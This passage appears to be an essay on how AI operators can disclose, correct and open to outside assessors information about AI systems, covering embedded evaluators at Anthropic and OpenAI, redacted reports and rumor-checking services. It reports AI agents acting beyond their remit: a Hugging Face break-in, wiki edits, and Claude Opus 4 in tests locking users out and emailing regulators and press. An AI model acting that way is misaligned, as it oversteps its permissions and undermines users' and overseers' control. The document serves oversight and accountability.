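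An operator that uses labels has to use them consistently. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Customers who see "a person wrote this" on some replies will probably assume that software wrote the rest. If the operator labels only half of the replies people write, the labels could make customers overestimate the software's autonomy more than they did before.

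Customers can't easily check a label on a single reply, so an operator can also publish totals, such as the share of purchases that workers completed last month, and let an auditor compare them with payroll records. Without totals, many small hints about who did what would probably give people material for theories they can't test, as the visible hints in the Facebook experiment did.

### Incident reports with visible corrections

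An incident report is for everyone who heard about an event, including people who never use the system. A useful one separates what the agent did from what the operator thinks caused it, because the explanation is more likely to need correcting. The outside review overturned OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in. If a company quietly replaces its first account, people who remember it have reason to suspect a cover-up, and people who copied it will go on spreading the mistake. Leaving the old text visible, with the date and reason for each change, lets both groups see what happened.

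METR, the research organization that helped review that break-in, also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI automating research, and found that the report did not support its conclusion (METR, 2026). When METR updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, it kept both versions public and listed the differences.

Visible corrections can't reveal incidents that an operator leaves out. Outsiders found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki because the site had its own public edit history. An operator could make omissions easier to detect by stating in advance which kinds of incident it will report and how soon, so that failing to report one would break a promise.

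### Outside assessors

Users cannot inspect a training run or a company's internal messages, but an operator can let outsiders do so. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release comes too late, because some of the worst problems may arise while a company is training the model or using it internally. Apollo sees the Hugging Face incident as an example. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of assessment itself, but the incident supports the conclusion.

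In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "employee-like" access for outside assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing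 what was removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16, each with a narrower task. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on OpenAI's descriptions and Apollo's terms, both quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
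| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents; tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can remove information in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
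| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward; METR sets its own priorities within that run | METR publishes after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior; six weeks, with a handful of models | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can also ask to remove other private information |
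| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some for the public |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full findings, including those about internal models. That may help the company correct itself, but it doesn't help members of the public who want to know what those models did.

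The two companies differ most in how assessors can use what employees tell them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that no one had acted on a warning for a month, Apollo could investigate the claim but not yet publish it. It could, however, report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

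Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki incident, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise.

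### What readers learn from a redacted report

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how much readers still have to take on trust. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

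Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the October announcement described. The report also says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

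METR's report was still useful because METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was probably accurate, but it gave a different impression, which outsiders could have noticed only by seeing both versions.

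Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would exclude METR. However, METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

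METR published the difference between Anthropic's two reports, which is some evidence that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. That doesn't answer the objection about authority. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government, and a bank can't make them leave. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such assessors.

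Assessors can also become a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but counted both incidents as near misses. An organization that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target, so operators have a legitimate reason to limit what information its staff take away.

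Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, warned that assessors who test only the model may miss what the harness adds. Better access won't solve this problem. These assessors also study catastrophic risks and training, not whether a dispatch app punishes couriers, so they miss even more of what a dependent community needs to know. Couriers would need an assessor with access to the app's dispatch rules and permission to answer the couriers' own questions.

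### How much to explain

Operators can't assume that explaining more will make people trust them more. For *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who graded one another's essays. Software then adjusted the grades to correct for biased or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and some got the grade, the explanation, the original grades and how the software had changed them.

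Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the short explanation raised trust and the additional detail lowered it again. Among those who got about the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference. Kizilcec measured trust, not whether students could tell a fair grade from an unfair one, though people often cite the result as evidence that operators can be too transparent. A student who sees that classmates gave a higher grade than the software did may have a good reason to trust the software less. The groups were also small. An even split across the three versions and the two kinds of expectation would have put about 17 students in each group.

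Experiments with AI agents come closer to measuring whether people can check the work. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use a language model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights (*Plan-Then-Execute*, 2025). The agent wrote a step-by-step plan before it acted, and people could take part in both planning and execution. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary, but plans that only looked plausible easily misled them. Since a plan only describes intended steps, people also need to see what the agent did.

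*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who looked for mistakes in records of an agent's steps. They found the usual records cumbersome. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Users would have rated the display well in a survey, but an operator could have learned from a test with planted errors that it mostly saved them time.

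Both results favor a short answer first, with the full record one click away.

### Services that answer rumors

Logs and notices help people who look for them, but rumors also reach people who don't. In Kenya's Tana Delta, fighting between farming and herding communities killed well over 100 people in 2012 and 2013, and rumors of coming attacks made the tension worse. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian nonprofit, then set up a rumor-checking service called Una Hakika, which is Swahili for "Are you sure?". People report rumors by phone, by text message or to a local volunteer. Staff check each rumor with people who are likely to know whether it is true, then send what they find to the area where it is spreading.

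Una Hakika treats a rumor as a question, so people can report one without claiming to believe it. If the rumor is true, staff can confirm it and alert people who can help. The project has reported how many people use it and what they think of it. These figures indicate demand, but measuring how much violence the service prevented would require a comparison with similar villages that lacked it.

Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu tested similar messages in Zimbabwe (*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, 2020). They worked with a civil society group that people already trusted, which sent facts about COVID-19 to subscribers on WhatsApp. The messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random recipient would know more than a random non-recipient about 57% of the time. The researchers also estimated that the share of people who engaged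 in potentially harmful behavior, such as ignoring the lockdown, was 30 percentage points lower among recipients. That difference is surprisingly large given the small gain in knowledge, and it relies on people's own reports of their behavior.

In a later study in South Africa, Bowles and other colleagues encouraged people to follow regular fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months. People who did so became better at recognizing false stories they had not seen before, especially if they got the fact-checks as short texts.

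A union or a programmers' forum could run a service like this for an AI system. It could list each claim with its date, the evidence for and against it, and a verdict of true, false or unresolved. The operator would supply records, but somebody else should write the verdicts. Many claims about a model's reasons would stay unresolved for a long time. The people running the service would need to avoid settling them on the operator's word alone.

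### Two notices

An operator may need to correct both under-attribution and over-attribution. This invented notice is for users who think that somebody at the company watches their coding agent:

> You set the task, and the agent chooses the steps. While "run without asking" is on, the agent can change and delete files without your approval. Nobody at our company checks commands before they run. You can see this by asking the agent to delete a test file and then opening History.

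Another is for users who think the agent has begun to work at night on its own initiative:

> On March 4, a member of your team scheduled the run that started at 3:00 this morning. The agent chose the steps after that, but not the start time. Schedule shows who set up each run, and you can compare the times with your own server's records.

Both notices answer specific questions and give the reader a way to check the answers, and neither uses the word "autonomous". The notice about the night run also says that the agent chose its steps, because a reader who learns that a person scheduled the run might otherwise conclude that a person planned all of it.

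An operator can test for overcorrection by asking about something the notice doesn't mention. Suppose the agent can't send e-mail without approval, and 20% of users wrongly think it can. If that figure rises to 35% after they read the notice about deleted files, the notice has made this mistake more common while correcting another.

### When a disclosure starts the rumor

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long document about its safety tests. In some of them, researchers gave the model a command line and e-mail, told it something like "take initiative", and let it find evidence of serious wrongdoing. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or e-mailing the press and the police. In one test, it wrote to US regulators about a fictitious company's falsified drug trial.

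Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the behavior in a post on X that circulated without an explanation of the test conditions. Many readers concluded that Anthropic had designed its product to inform on users, and some called it "ratting mode". Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behavior "isn't a new Claude feature" and was "not possible in normal usage".

The rumor was wrong about the goal, because Anthropic discovered the behavior in tests and did not design it as a service. It was partly right about the steps, because nobody had told the model to contact a regulator. Bowman's correction could also mislead people. The model could not e-mail anyone from an ordinary chat window, but a customer who connected it to e-mail and told it to act boldly could come close to recreating the test. Anthropic's document advised caution about such instructions.

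Outsiders could check Anthropic's findings about when its model would report wrongdoing. The software developer Theo Browne built a public test called SnitchBench and found that several companies' models would do so under similar conditions. Anyone who ran the test could see how much the behavior depended on the tools and instructions. Anthropic would have started fewer rumors by keeping its findings secret, but its customers would then have learned about the behavior from an incident. It could have reduced the confusion by stating the behavior and its conditions in one sentence, because readers were bound to quote a single sentence.

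### What an operator can't or shouldn't disclose

Operators have good reasons to withhold some things, including other customers' data, security flaws they haven't fixed, and the exact rules of a fraud filter, which would help people evade it. They can still say that they are withholding something, what kind of information it is, and when they expect to release it.

Hashes can help here too. OpenAI could now publish a hash of the prompt it left out of its Hugging Face report. If it published the prompt later, anyone could confirm that the company hadn't altered it in between. OpenAI would need to add a long random string to the prompt before calculating the hash, or outsiders could test guesses at a short prompt until one matched. An assessor would still have to confirm that the researchers had used this prompt, because the hash wouldn't show that.

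The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Even with a record of every command an agent ran, an operator may not know why the agent chose them. A confident explanation would then be a guess, and publishing it as a finding would start another rumor.

The operator can still investigate by experiment. Suppose it gives the agent the same task 100 times in a copy of the original project, and the agent deletes the configuration file 90 times. When the operator renames the file to remove the word "old" and changes nothing else, the agent deletes it 30 times. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, so the name matters, but something else must matter too, because the agent still deletes the renamed file 30 times. The operator can publish the project, the settings and both counts without claiming to know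 what went on inside the model, and a programmer who doubts the result can repeat the test.
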